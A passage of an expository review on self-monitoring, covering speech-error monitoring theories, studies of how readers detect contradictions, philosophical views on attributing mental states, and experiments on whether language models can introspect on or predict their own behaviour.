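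According to the psycholinguist Willem Levelt's perceptual loop theory, speakers check their own speech with the system they use to understand other people. They hear their spoken words through an outer loop and check planned words through an inner loop before saying them. Roelofs defends a version of this theory and adds a comparison step. Suppose someone sees a picture of a cat and selects the concept CAT, but picks the word "dog". The sounds planned for "dog" go through the inner loop to the comprehension system, which recognises the word. A simple rule then compares this word with the selected concept and detects the mismatch.

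Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, argues that the internal check uses information from the production system itself. In the model she developed with Dell and Schwartz, the picture activates features such as "feline", and these activate words. After a fixed time the model selects the most active word and measures conflict, which is high when the two most active words are close together:

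$$\text{gap} = a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{second}}, \qquad \text{small gap} = \text{high conflict}$$

If "cat" has an activation of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the gap is 0.8 and there is little conflict. If both have 0.3, there is no gap and an error is likely. The model measures conflict the same way for the sounds of the word, and if conflict at either level passes a set threshold, it treats the response as an error. Nozari uses these activations to criticise a button-press study that had been evidence against conflict monitoring. That study's measure multiplied the two activations, which gives 0.09 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

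Nozari compares this monitor to a smoke detector, which can signal a fire without any information about what a fire is. The monitor needs no copy of the right answer, which would explain why people with aphasia (language problems caused by brain damage) sometimes say "dog… no" when they can't produce the right word. A monitor that works by comparison needs two representations. Nozari accepts that speakers have separate representations of sounds for speaking and for listening, but she knows of no evidence that they have two sets of words.

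The two sides read much of the evidence from patients differently. If speakers monitor themselves through comprehension, one might expect people with poor comprehension to miss their own errors. Two studies of aphasia, one by Nozari and her colleagues, found no correlation between comprehension and error detection, but a study of 48 stroke patients did find one. Roelofs says his theory allows one ability to be impaired without the other. He cites a woman who had great difficulty recognising sounds, including animal noises and familiar tunes, but monitored her own speech well, possibly because her inner loop survived the damage. He also cites a man who understood speech well but monitored his own poorly, which could happen if the comparison step was damaged.

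Nozari found that in 29 people with aphasia, the share of their meaning errors that they detected was related to the estimated strength of the connections between meanings and words, but not to the connections between words and sounds or to comprehension scores. She and others also found a relationship between production and the monitoring of word errors in 62 children and in 20 bilingual adults speaking their second language. These results are hard to explain if the monitor receives only the finished word. But Roelofs's monitor makes comparisons at several levels, so weak connections at one level might also make its comparisons there less reliable. The correlations suggest that the state of the production system matters for monitoring, but they don't establish that the monitor uses conflict as its signal.

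Roelofs's best experimental evidence comes from people listening to their inner speech. Participants saw a picture and pressed a button if its name contained a certain sound. Their speed depended on the point at which the name becomes distinguishable from every other word in the language. That point also affects how fast people recognise words they hear, but it did not affect how fast participants named the pictures aloud. Nozari agrees that people can monitor inner speech this way when silent, but doubts that they do so while talking. In another experiment, people searched words in their heads for certain sounds while counting aloud. Roelofs emphasises that they could still do it, while Nozari emphasises that counting slowed them by an average of 62 milliseconds for sounds at the start of a word. Both descriptions are accurate, but a deliberate search while counting is weak evidence about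 what speakers do in ordinary conversation.

The dispute between Nozari and Roelofs persists partly because they define a comprehension-based monitor differently. Nozari considers conscious, deliberate checking essential to it. People typing dictated words were unaware of 10 to 20% of the errors they had just corrected, so she counts this result as evidence against such monitors. Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, replies that a monitor is comprehension-based if it uses the comprehension system, whether or not the speaker is conscious of it. On his definition, the typing result doesn't count against the theory.

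Both theories can also accommodate unfavourable correlations. Roelofs can attribute a mismatch between comprehension and monitoring to damage in the comparison step or the inner loop. Nozari says a person's threshold for treating conflict as an error may shift, so a missing correlation between production and monitoring isn't conclusive either. They also interpret the same brain scans differently. Nozari doubts that a single mechanism could do everything speakers need, from adjusting their volume to revising their grammar, while Roelofs thinks it simpler to assume one system handles both inner and overt speech.

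In Roelofs's model, the self-check is a comparison made after the comprehension system has processed the planned word. In Nozari's, conflict arises in the first-order process of choosing a word, and the only second-order part is whatever treats high conflict as a sign of error. Nozari's mechanism would be easier to extend to failures of understanding, because listeners, unlike speakers, have no intended message of their own to compare the words with. They could still detect trouble if two interpretations were equally active, without knowing which was right. This is an extrapolation, since both models are about speaking.

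## Behavioural tests: when readers notice that they have not understood

Psychologists usually can't tell which sentences a reader has failed to understand. So in the error-detection method, they put a contradiction, a gap or an irrelevant sentence into a passage and look for signs that the reader has noticed it.

### Planting an error

Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave children in the third to sixth grades short essays that contradicted themselves. One essay explained that fish need light to see and that there is no light at the bottom of the ocean, then described fish there that recognise their food by its colour. The contradiction was explicit in some essays and had to be inferred in others. Children often missed the contradictions even though they could recall the sentences. Two years earlier, she had given younger children incomplete instructions, such as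 rules for a card game in which the "special card" wins, with no explanation of which card was special.

In follow-up studies, Markman had children repeat the two conflicting sentences, so that both were in working memory (the small amount of information a person can keep active at once). She also warned some children that there was a problem. She concluded that to notice a contradiction, a child has to store the information, draw any necessary inferences, hold both statements in working memory and compare them. In her view, the children could do these things but didn't do them spontaneously.

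Winograd and Johnston measured how much prompting children needed before they mentioned an error. Each of their 20 sixth-graders read four stories. After each story, an experimenter went through a list of prompts that began with "Any comments?" and later included "Are there any sentences that don't fit?" Five of the nine better readers mentioned all four errors, but only two of the eleven weaker readers did.

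One of the four errors may not have been an error for every child. It involved a teacher in a story set in a church, and some children apparently assumed the teacher taught Sunday school, so the sentence made sense to them. Excluding that story, eight of the better readers and five of the weaker ones mentioned every remaining error.

Three of the prompts, including "Does everything sound all right?", never led a child to mention the error. But when the experimenter asked about sentences that didn't fit, children mentioned five of the 22 errors they had not yet brought up. They may have noticed these errors earlier and kept quiet. Or the question may have made them search the story for an error for the first time, in which case the prompt produced the self-check it was supposed to measure. Winograd and Johnston concluded that the method is best at measuring whether readers can report an error.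 They recommended adding measures that don't depend on what people say about their own thinking, since people may just give a plausible explanation.

### Slowing down and speaking up

One such measure is reading time, which Baker and Anderson (1981) recorded along with readers' reports in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*. Ninety college students read history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, using keys to move forward or back. In one version of a passage on Muslim civilisation, a paragraph began by describing a poor economy but went on to describe successful industries and flourishing agriculture. Another version said the textile industry was government-owned, just after saying that all industries were in private hands.

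The students spent longer on sentences that conflicted with something they had read. When the opening sentence was the false one, the researchers timed the second sentence. Everyone read the same second sentence, so its wording can't explain the extra time. About 31% of the students went straight back from the second sentence to the first, compared with 7.5% when the two agreed. Warning half of the students about contradictions in advance made no difference.

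Afterwards, the students saw the paragraphs again and tried to pick out the inconsistent sentence in each, if there was one. About two-thirds of their answers were correct. Students who had slowed down at a contradiction were no more likely to identify it than those who hadn't. But most of those who had slowed down and identified it said they had noticed it on first reading (23 of 30 for main ideas and 19 of 22 for details). Some of the others may have found it only on rereading, so this test measured more than what students had registered while first reading.

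Children may also slow down at an inconsistency without reporting it. Zabrucky and Ratner (1986), in *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, found that both third- and sixth-graders read inconsistent sentences more slowly than control sentences, but the sixth-graders were more likely to look back and to report the problem. Kim and colleagues (2018) tracked the eye movements of 319 second-graders and found that even these younger children looked longer at words that didn't fit and looked back more often.

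*Text validation* (Singer and colleagues, 2023) first confirmed that adults read more slowly at contradictions. It then asked readers to judge whether sentences were consistent, and they overlooked almost half of the contradictions. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) repeated the judgement task with 180 adults. In one story, two elderly men walk through a park and see people playing cards. Several sentences later, one of the men wants to go back to the chess game. Participants judged every sentence against everything before it. They flagged only 57% of the contradictory sentences, though they wrongly flagged only about 4% of the consistent ones. Adding a drawing of the card game didn't help.

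Reading-time effects are averages, so they would appear even if readers slowed down only at the contradictions they noticed. The slowdown therefore doesn't establish that readers registered the other contradictions without becoming aware of them. To find out whether they did, researchers need to compare reading behaviour and reports for the same person reading the same sentence.

Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*, review experiments from their own laboratory that did this. Participants read sentences while a camera tracked their eyes. After each critical sentence, they answered the question "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" Comprehension questions followed the other sentences, so that the task would feel less like proofreading. How often readers noticed an error depended heavily on its type:

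| Error | Example | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | Amanda jumped off the swing swing… | about 90% |
| Two words swapped | The boy on sat the school bus. | about 86% |
| Missing "the" | Amanda jumped off swing… | 67% |
| Repeated "the" | Amanda jumped off the the swing… | 46% |

When readers noticed a repeated "the", they had looked longer at both copies than at the single "the" in a normal sentence. When they missed it, their eye movements were statistically indistinguishable from those for a correct sentence. The results for swapped words were similar. Skipping explained only some of the misses, because readers who looked directly at both copies of "the" noticed the repetition only 66% of the time.

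These results count against the idea that readers routinely register errors they don't report, at least for small slips in wording. Readers may respond differently to contradictions between distant sentences, and eye movements may not show everything a reader registers. Huang and Staub suggest recording brain activity when readers miss errors to find out.

They favour an explanation in which readers work out what the writer probably meant. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an intended sentence, given the words that the reader seems to see:

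$$P(\text{intended} \mid \text{seen}) \propto P(\text{intended}) \times P(\text{seen} \mid \text{intended})$$

A sentence with one "the" is much more likely than a sentence with two, and the extra copy could easily be the writer's slip or the reader's misreading. An extra "swing" is harder to explain this way. But readers' eyes didn't slow down, as they should have if readers had first perceived the error and then corrected it. Huang and Staub therefore suggest that readers sometimes hold two words briefly before fitting either into the sentence, and settle on the sensible arrangement as part of normal interpretation. If so, there was no incomprehension for a self-check to detect, because the first-order process had already repaired the sentence and the reader understood what the writer meant.

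### Forgotten or never compared

This explanation works less well for contradictions between sentences, where no small slip would reconcile the two statements. Suppose a story describes Mary as a strict vegetarian and later has her order a cheeseburger. A reader who misses the problem may no longer have the earlier fact in mind, or may have it available but not compare it with the new sentence. In *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text*, Vosniadou, Pearson and Rogers (1988) similarly asked whether children fail to represent the two statements in memory or fail to compare them.

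Varying the distance between the conflicting sentences can help separate these explanations. If the sentences are next to each other, the earlier fact should still be in working memory, and the reader only has to compare the two. If a long passage separates them, the reader also has to retrieve the fact. A reader who slows down only when the sentences are close together can make the comparison, so they probably miss the conflict at longer distances because the earlier fact is not available to them.

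In 2012, van der Schoot and colleagues found this pattern in 10- to 12-year-olds with poor comprehension, while good comprehenders slowed down at both distances. But Joseph, Wonnacott and Nation (2021), in *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*, point out that most of these effects were significant when the analysis compared average times for each child, but not for each text. The effects may have depended on the particular stories.

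*Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* (Wassenburg, Beker and colleagues, 2015) used the same method with 192 children in the fourth and sixth grades. In one story, Steve studies hard for a test and gets an F, but is very happy and can't wait to tell his parents. The sentence about his happiness came either immediately after the grade or after four sentences on another subject, such as how the teacher marked the tests. Other stories contained contradictions about causes, times or places.

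When the sentences were adjacent, the children slowed down at contradictions about emotions and causes but not at those about times and places. When the sentences were further apart, they slowed down only at contradictions about emotions. So the children could compare causes, but they seem to have lost the information over the longer distance. Distance can't explain why they didn't slow down at contradictions about times and places even in adjacent sentences. They may not have compared the two facts, or they may have missed an inference needed to see the conflict, one of the steps on Markman's list.

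Researchers can also reduce the load on memory, as Markman did by having children repeat both sentences. If a child still misses the contradiction, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. It is also unlikely to explain the errors in the last part of Baker and Anderson's experiment, where students had the whole paragraph in front of them and knew that some paragraphs contained contradictions. About a third of their answers were still wrong. Some students may have found an interpretation that made the sentences fit, or compared them with something other than each other. In a follow-up study, only 29% of students correctly said that an unaltered paragraph contained no inconsistency, and many objected to statements that clashed with their own beliefs about history.

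Frick and Schüler tested memory at the end of their first experiment, with questions such as which game the men in the park had been playing. For stories without pictures, participants missed 44% of the contradictions, but in 78% of cases they later chose the earlier fact, either alone or together with the later one. Even if they had missed the contradiction in all of the remaining 22%, they would still have chosen the earlier fact for about half of the contradictions they missed. Some of these answers may have been guesses, and a fact that someone can retrieve when asked may not have been active when they read the contradictory sentence. Still, the results make it unlikely that forgetting the earlier fact explains most of the missed contradictions.

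### The feeling of having understood

In the Moses illusion, the reader already knows the relevant fact. In the original 1981 experiment, which Baker and colleagues describe, most people answered "two" to the question about Moses and the ark, but they didn't make this mistake when the question contained a name without strong biblical connections. So people seem to have made only a rough comparison, which Moses passed because he has so much in common with Noah. Frick and Schüler summarise a theory of reading that describes a similar process, in which new information is matched against old by how many features they share, without always checking how those features are related.

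Two later experiments found the same effect with short passages. In one passage, about a child abuse trial, the court sentences the victim to ten years. In another, the owner of a struggling record shop tells the manager to sell more letters. Participants noticed 94% of the errors that had little to do with the setting, such as "letters", but only about two-thirds of those that fitted the general topic, such as "victim".

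In the illusion of knowing, readers also believe that they have understood. Glenberg and his colleagues required a high self-rating of understanding, so they were less likely to be counting people who had noticed a problem and kept quiet. Their text on public opinion may have encouraged the illusion by using the phrase "this stability", which implies that the stability has been established. A reader may therefore look for an explanation of the stability without checking whether there was any.

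Other studies don't plant errors at all. People read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. Researchers then calculate how well each person's ratings predict their scores. A common measure is gamma, which compares the texts in pairs:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

*C* is the number of pairs in which the person gave the higher rating to the text they scored better on, and *D* is the number in which they gave it to the other text. For example, if someone rates three texts 4, 3 and 2 and scores 9, 5 and 7 on the tests, *C* is 2 and *D* is 1, so gamma is 1/3. Gamma does not measure overconfidence, so someone who overestimates every score by the same amount can still have a perfect gamma of 1.

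In a review of research, Baker (1989) called adult readers "remarkably unsuccessful" at judging how well they had understood a text. More recent meta-analyses have found average correlations of only about 0.2 between readers' judgements and their test scores. A gamma of 0.2 would mean that readers put 60% of pairs of texts in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing.

One explanation is Koriat's cue-utilisation account, in which people infer their understanding from cues rather than inspecting it directly. These cues include how smoothly the text read (its fluency), how familiar the topic feels, and how much of the content comes to mind. The accuracy of a judgement therefore depends on how well the cues reflect actual understanding. For example, someone who has read a lot about economics may feel confident after reading a new article on the money supply because the terms are familiar,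 even if they didn't follow its argument.

This account predicts that better cues should improve people's judgements, and they do. In several experiments, students who wrote a summary or a list of keywords some time after reading judged their comprehension more accurately than students who wrote one immediately or not at all. Even a poorly understood text is fresh in the mind right after reading, so being able to recall it is little evidence of understanding. After a delay, students recall a text they understood well more easily than one they didn't, so ease of recall becomes a useful cue.

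A reader who judges their understanding from cues can still have a self-check. Some cues are on the surface of the text, such as long sentences, and a teacher who knows only which article a student read could use them to predict that the student will find it difficult. Other cues, such as how smoothly the article read or how much the student can recall, depend on processes inside the student and could differ between two students reading the same page. If these internal cues affect whether the student rereads the article, they are part of a self-check, though not always a reliable one.

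### From timing to location

Behaviour can also help show when a self-check registers a problem. In the experiments with swapped words, readers who noticed the error slowed down at the second of the two words, where the sentence first became ungrammatical. They must therefore have begun to register the error by the time their eyes left that word. Joseph and colleagues found that when 8- to 13-year-olds had to make an inference to see an inconsistency in a passage, their eye movements showed a reaction only very late. This suggests that the children registered these problems after recognising the words, while trying to connect the sentence with the rest of the passage.

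It is much harder to work out from behaviour which part of the reader does the checking. One reader might have a separate monitor that inspects each interpretation and stops the eyes when it finds a conflict. In another, interpretation itself might stall when two facts don't fit together, and the delay might prompt the reader to look back. Both readers could slow down at the same word, reread the same sentence and say that it made no sense. The difference would show if something disabled the monitor but left interpretation intact, but testing that would require an experiment on the brain rather than a change to the text.

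## Comparing a system's self-report with an outside observer's judgement

An observer who sees two readers reread the same sentence might say that both are monitoring their own understanding. It isn't obvious whether this refers to a process inside each reader or is just a useful way of describing what they do.

### A fact or a useful description?

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether you believe there is milk in the fridge is a fact about what is inside you, like whether you have a virus, and other people can make good guesses about it. On the second, it is more like whether you have style or talent, where the answer depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett accepts part of each view. He thinks belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by using a certain strategy for predicting behaviour, and confirm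 it only by seeing how well the strategy works.

Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer can instead take the physical stance and predict from the laws of physics, or take the design stance and assume that the thing will work as designed. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, but they would need physics to predict what it would do when full of liquid helium. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance really is a believer, "whatever its innards", as he put it in a 1988 summary that PsychTable reproduces.

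Dennett applies the intentional stance even to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks what talk of beliefs and desires adds to a mechanical description. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Saying that it wants food identifies what these behaviours have in common, which physiology alone probably wouldn't reveal. By that standard there is little reason to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, because a description of its switch already covers everything it does.

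The student with the economics textbook passes Bennett's test easily. If she thinks she hasn't followed a paragraph, she may reread it, look up a word or phone a friend. But the intentional stance doesn't show where her self-check happens. Suppose a tutor watches her face through a camera and tells her through an earpiece to reread whenever she looks lost. An observer across the library could still predict her behaviour just as well by assuming that she monitors her own understanding, even though the tutor does the checking. The observer could discover the tutor's role only by finding out what produces her behaviour, which means moving to the design stance.

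In the Chinese Room argument, Searle accepted that computers manipulate symbols but denied that this gives them understanding. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he also denied that manipulating symbols is an intrinsic physical feature of anything. *Searle's Argument* sets out his reasoning. If many kinds of hardware can run the same program, then anything can be viewed as following rules for symbols, so being a symbol manipulator depends on how someone views a thing and isn't part of its physics. As Preston explains, Searle thinks that counting only systems with the right internal causes as running a program misses the deeper problem that something is a symbol only relative to an observer. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), which criticises Searle's arguments, points out that this claim is separate from the Chinese Room argument because it questions whether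 the machine has any symbols to understand.

On Searle's view, the metal strip in a thermostat bends whatever anyone thinks, but the bend stands for 20 degrees only because people use it that way. A program's self-check would likewise exist only under an interpretation that we supply, whereas the student's feeling of being lost is a fact about her that does not depend on an observer.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can answer that a check belongs to a system if the system's own processing produces the signal and uses it. The signal must have certain causes and effects, which anyone can test by interfering with them, but it need not be a symbol. If someone cuts the wire from the thermostat to the boiler, the boiler stops responding to the temperature, however they describe the thermostat. Searle's argument still has some force about what counts as failure. A cold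 room is a failure only relative to what its occupants want, and a program misreads a sentence only relative to some standard for reading it correctly. But once someone has chosen the standard, it is a matter of fact whether the program contains a state that tracks success by that standard and affects what the program does.

An ordinary thermostat produces and uses its own signal, but the signal is about the room, so it isn't a self-check. A more advanced one might register that the boiler had run for three hours without warming the room, then switch it off and display a fault code. That would be a check on its own performance, though not on its understanding. The student's self-check is her own if her difficulty with the paragraph sends her back to it, but it belongs to her and the tutor together if the tutor has to point out the difficulty.

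### Judging one's own temperature

If the signal arises inside the student, she may be able to report things about her understanding that the tutor couldn't work out from the page and her face. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. A person knows whether she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, but others have to infer it from her expression, what she says or a physiological measurement. Researchers have used this difference to test whether language models can introspect, but they disagree about how large it must be.

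In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection. A model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The model was probably imitating how human writers describe their work, so this report does not meet the definition.

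Their second case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software uses the temperature *T* to turn the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If one word scores 2 and another scores 1, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 1.9 times as likely at 1.5. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

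Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the model's sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Gemini can't look up the setting, but the setting affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. So these reports count as introspection under the lightweight definition, although the model didn't always answer correctly.

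Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. If the person reads it and says correctly that they have a fever, their internal state caused an accurate report. But few people would call that introspection, since anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a process is introspective only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power could analyse a model's activations in detail. A model that could report the same facts using less computation would still have an advantage.

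They then repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google, at settings from 0 to 2. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Whatever the real setting was, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. In a second study, models judged the temperature behind sentences that they or other models had written. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and models that had just written a sentence did no better than outsiders.

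Temperature is unusually hard for a model to introspect on. It is applied only after the network has computed its scores, so it affects the model's internal state only through the words already chosen. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about states that arise earlier, such as a failed attempt to recall a fact. But it illustrates why accurate reports aren't enough to demonstrate introspection, since a model could get many of them right by judging the style of the text.

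A self-check for understanding doesn't have to meet the stricter definition. A student might discover by rereading her muddled notes that she hasn't understood a chapter, and a tutor with the same notes could reach the same verdict. Her discovery would still be a self-check if it sent her back to the chapter. Privileged access would add evidence that the signal came from something inside her that the notes don't reveal.

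### How people explain themselves

People don't always have this advantage over outsiders either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants explained their own behaviour. In one, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they favoured the rightmost pair. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

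In other experiments, outsiders were given only a description of the situation and guessed what would influence a person in it. Their guesses often matched the participants' own explanations, even when both were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with the same everyday theories they would apply to anyone else.

This conclusion is about the causes of behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of other things, such as what they are feeling or paying attention to. A student could therefore be right that she is lost but wrong about why. She might blame the long words in a paragraph when she is lost because she skipped a sentence.

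### Models predicting themselves and each other

With language models, researchers can make the comparison more demanding by training the outside observer on thousands of examples of the system's behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, did this with questions about what a model would do in a hypothetical case. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

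Researchers trained each model on examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new sets of prompts.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

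Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new training on questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

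The advantage was limited to short answers. Models did no better than a simple guess at predicting how positive their film reviews would be or how long their responses would be. They also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. On this task, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

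Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may work by self-simulation, in which a model internally computes the word it would write and then works out the word's second letter. This would explain the trouble with film reviews, which are too long for a model to compose internally before answering. It would also make the model's privileged access rather ordinary. A student can predict whether she will remember the capital of Chad by trying to recall it, and she has an advantage over her tutor because the memory is hers.

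Similarity between models could also explain some of the results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that differences between two models can make one look introspective when it isn't. The study compared models' judgements of whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. If a model could consult its own knowledge of grammar, its judgements should match its own probabilities especially well. According to the survey *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the comparison covered 21 models, and the match depended on how similar two models were in general. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it would have an advantage even without introspection.

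*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better because they have privileged access to their own learned concepts, but denies that this shows any explicit awareness of how they process information.

### Can a model tell when it will be wrong?

Predicting whether one's own answer will be right is closer to monitoring comprehension than predicting a letter is. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models in one version of the test, and the two were about equally good in another. Neither result suggests that the models had private knowledge of their own mistakes.

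*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a model's self-report with an outside model's judgement can hide the first model's knowledge of itself. Models tend to get the same questions right, so the outside model can do well by predicting whether it would itself succeed. Similarly, a tutor with the same gaps in her knowledge as her student could predict the student's mistakes without knowing anything about the student.

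Ashuach and colleagues recorded the activations of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, as they read questions. They then trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. The models agreed in success or failure on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. The researchers then looked only at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong, and measured how much of the outsider's shortfall the model's own activations made up:

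$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{outsider}}}{1 - A_{\text{outsider}}}$$

Here *A* is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If *A* is 0.50 for a probe on an outsider's activations and 0.525 for a probe on the model's own, the gap closed is 5%. The advantage on factual questions was about this size, and it appeared for all three models and all three sets of factual questions. There was no advantage on mathematical questions.

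This selection of questions puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any sign in its activations that it will answer correctly itself points to the wrong prediction about the other model. The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret. But there would be no consistent gap if the activations contained only general information about how hard the questions were, so they must also contain information specific to each model.

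The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects each model's attempt to retrieve facts from its own memory, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem itself. They also found that much of the success in predicting factual answers remained when they stripped the questions down to names and nouns, so the signal may partly reflect how familiar a name is to the model. The researchers' probes made the predictions, so the results don't establish that the models use this information themselves.

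Results from other 2026 tests conflict on how far a model's advantage extends. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave four tasks to models with no special training, including predicting a word they would write and reconstructing which of several similar questions had led to an answer. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But a model's similarity to itself might again explain some of this difference.

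*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations instead of predictions. A model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. Some models wrote out their reasoning first, which could have helped them explain it, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't do this.

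*Would this change your answer?* (2026), by contrast, found no advantage for self-report. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how a model's behaviour would change if its prompt were different. When both models had trained on the same examples of one model's behaviour, the other model judged new claims about that behaviour as well as the model itself did.

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their internal states when they can't infer the target from the text. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score computed from its activations, such as how positive its internal representation of the sentence was. The model was told to raise the score but not how the scoring worked. The effects were small and inconsistent across four models and three sets of sentences. This task is harder than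 a self-check, since a student can notice her confusion and ask for help without directly changing it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. A model's advantage over an outside observer seems clearest when the answer depends on something that differs between models, such as which facts they can recall or which word they would write next. An observer with enough data has done about as well as the model at predicting its mathematical mistakes or the effect of a changed prompt.

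### Reading activations or reading the sentence?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions. One is privileged access, which means the report depends on internal states and nobody could produce it from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which means the report comes from a representation of the model's own first-order processing, such as "my answer was a guess". They applied these conditions to two experiments in which models appeared to read their own activations.

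In the first experiment, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed a model short sentences describing actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Each sentence had a label computed from the model's activations on it. After seeing many examples, the model had to supply the label for a new sentence. It often succeeded, which looked like evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

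But some of the labels came from a probe trained to separate descriptions of wrongdoing from innocent ones. A model could therefore do well by working out that the labels were about right and wrong. Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the moral labels before they trained the probe. The new probe still computed its labels from the activations, but they no longer had an obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

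Other labels came from the main directions in which the activations varied, without reference to morality. To predict these labels, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent a sentence's tokens before the first layer processes them. The classifiers had no access to the later activations from which the labels came, but they predicted the labels at least as well as the model did with the same number of examples.

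The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), involved prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for instance by suggesting that the capital of France was Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the true and the false answer each showed up in the model's activations, and sorted the results into three levels. The model then had to predict these levels from examples. Singh and colleagues gave their classifiers only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no other part of the prompt:

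| Accuracy in predicting the strength of | Model's own report | Classifier given two names |
|---|---|---|
| the true answer in Llama-3-70B | 46% | 50% |
| the false answer in Llama-3-70B | 54% | 55% |
| the true answer in Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 57% |
| the false answer in Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers were detecting simple properties, such as how common a name is. That would be a surface cue, like the length of a German word.

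In the second comparison, the classifiers trained on 450 prompts while the models saw only 30 examples, so it doesn't show that the classifiers learned as efficiently. But it does show that the input contained enough information to produce the models' results, which is sufficient to support the objection. The results with shuffled labels are harder to interpret, because a model with some access to its activations may still fail to learn an arbitrary pattern in them from examples. Singh and colleagues argue that these experiments don't demonstrate privileged access, but they don't claim to have proved that models lack it.

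### Why access isn't enough

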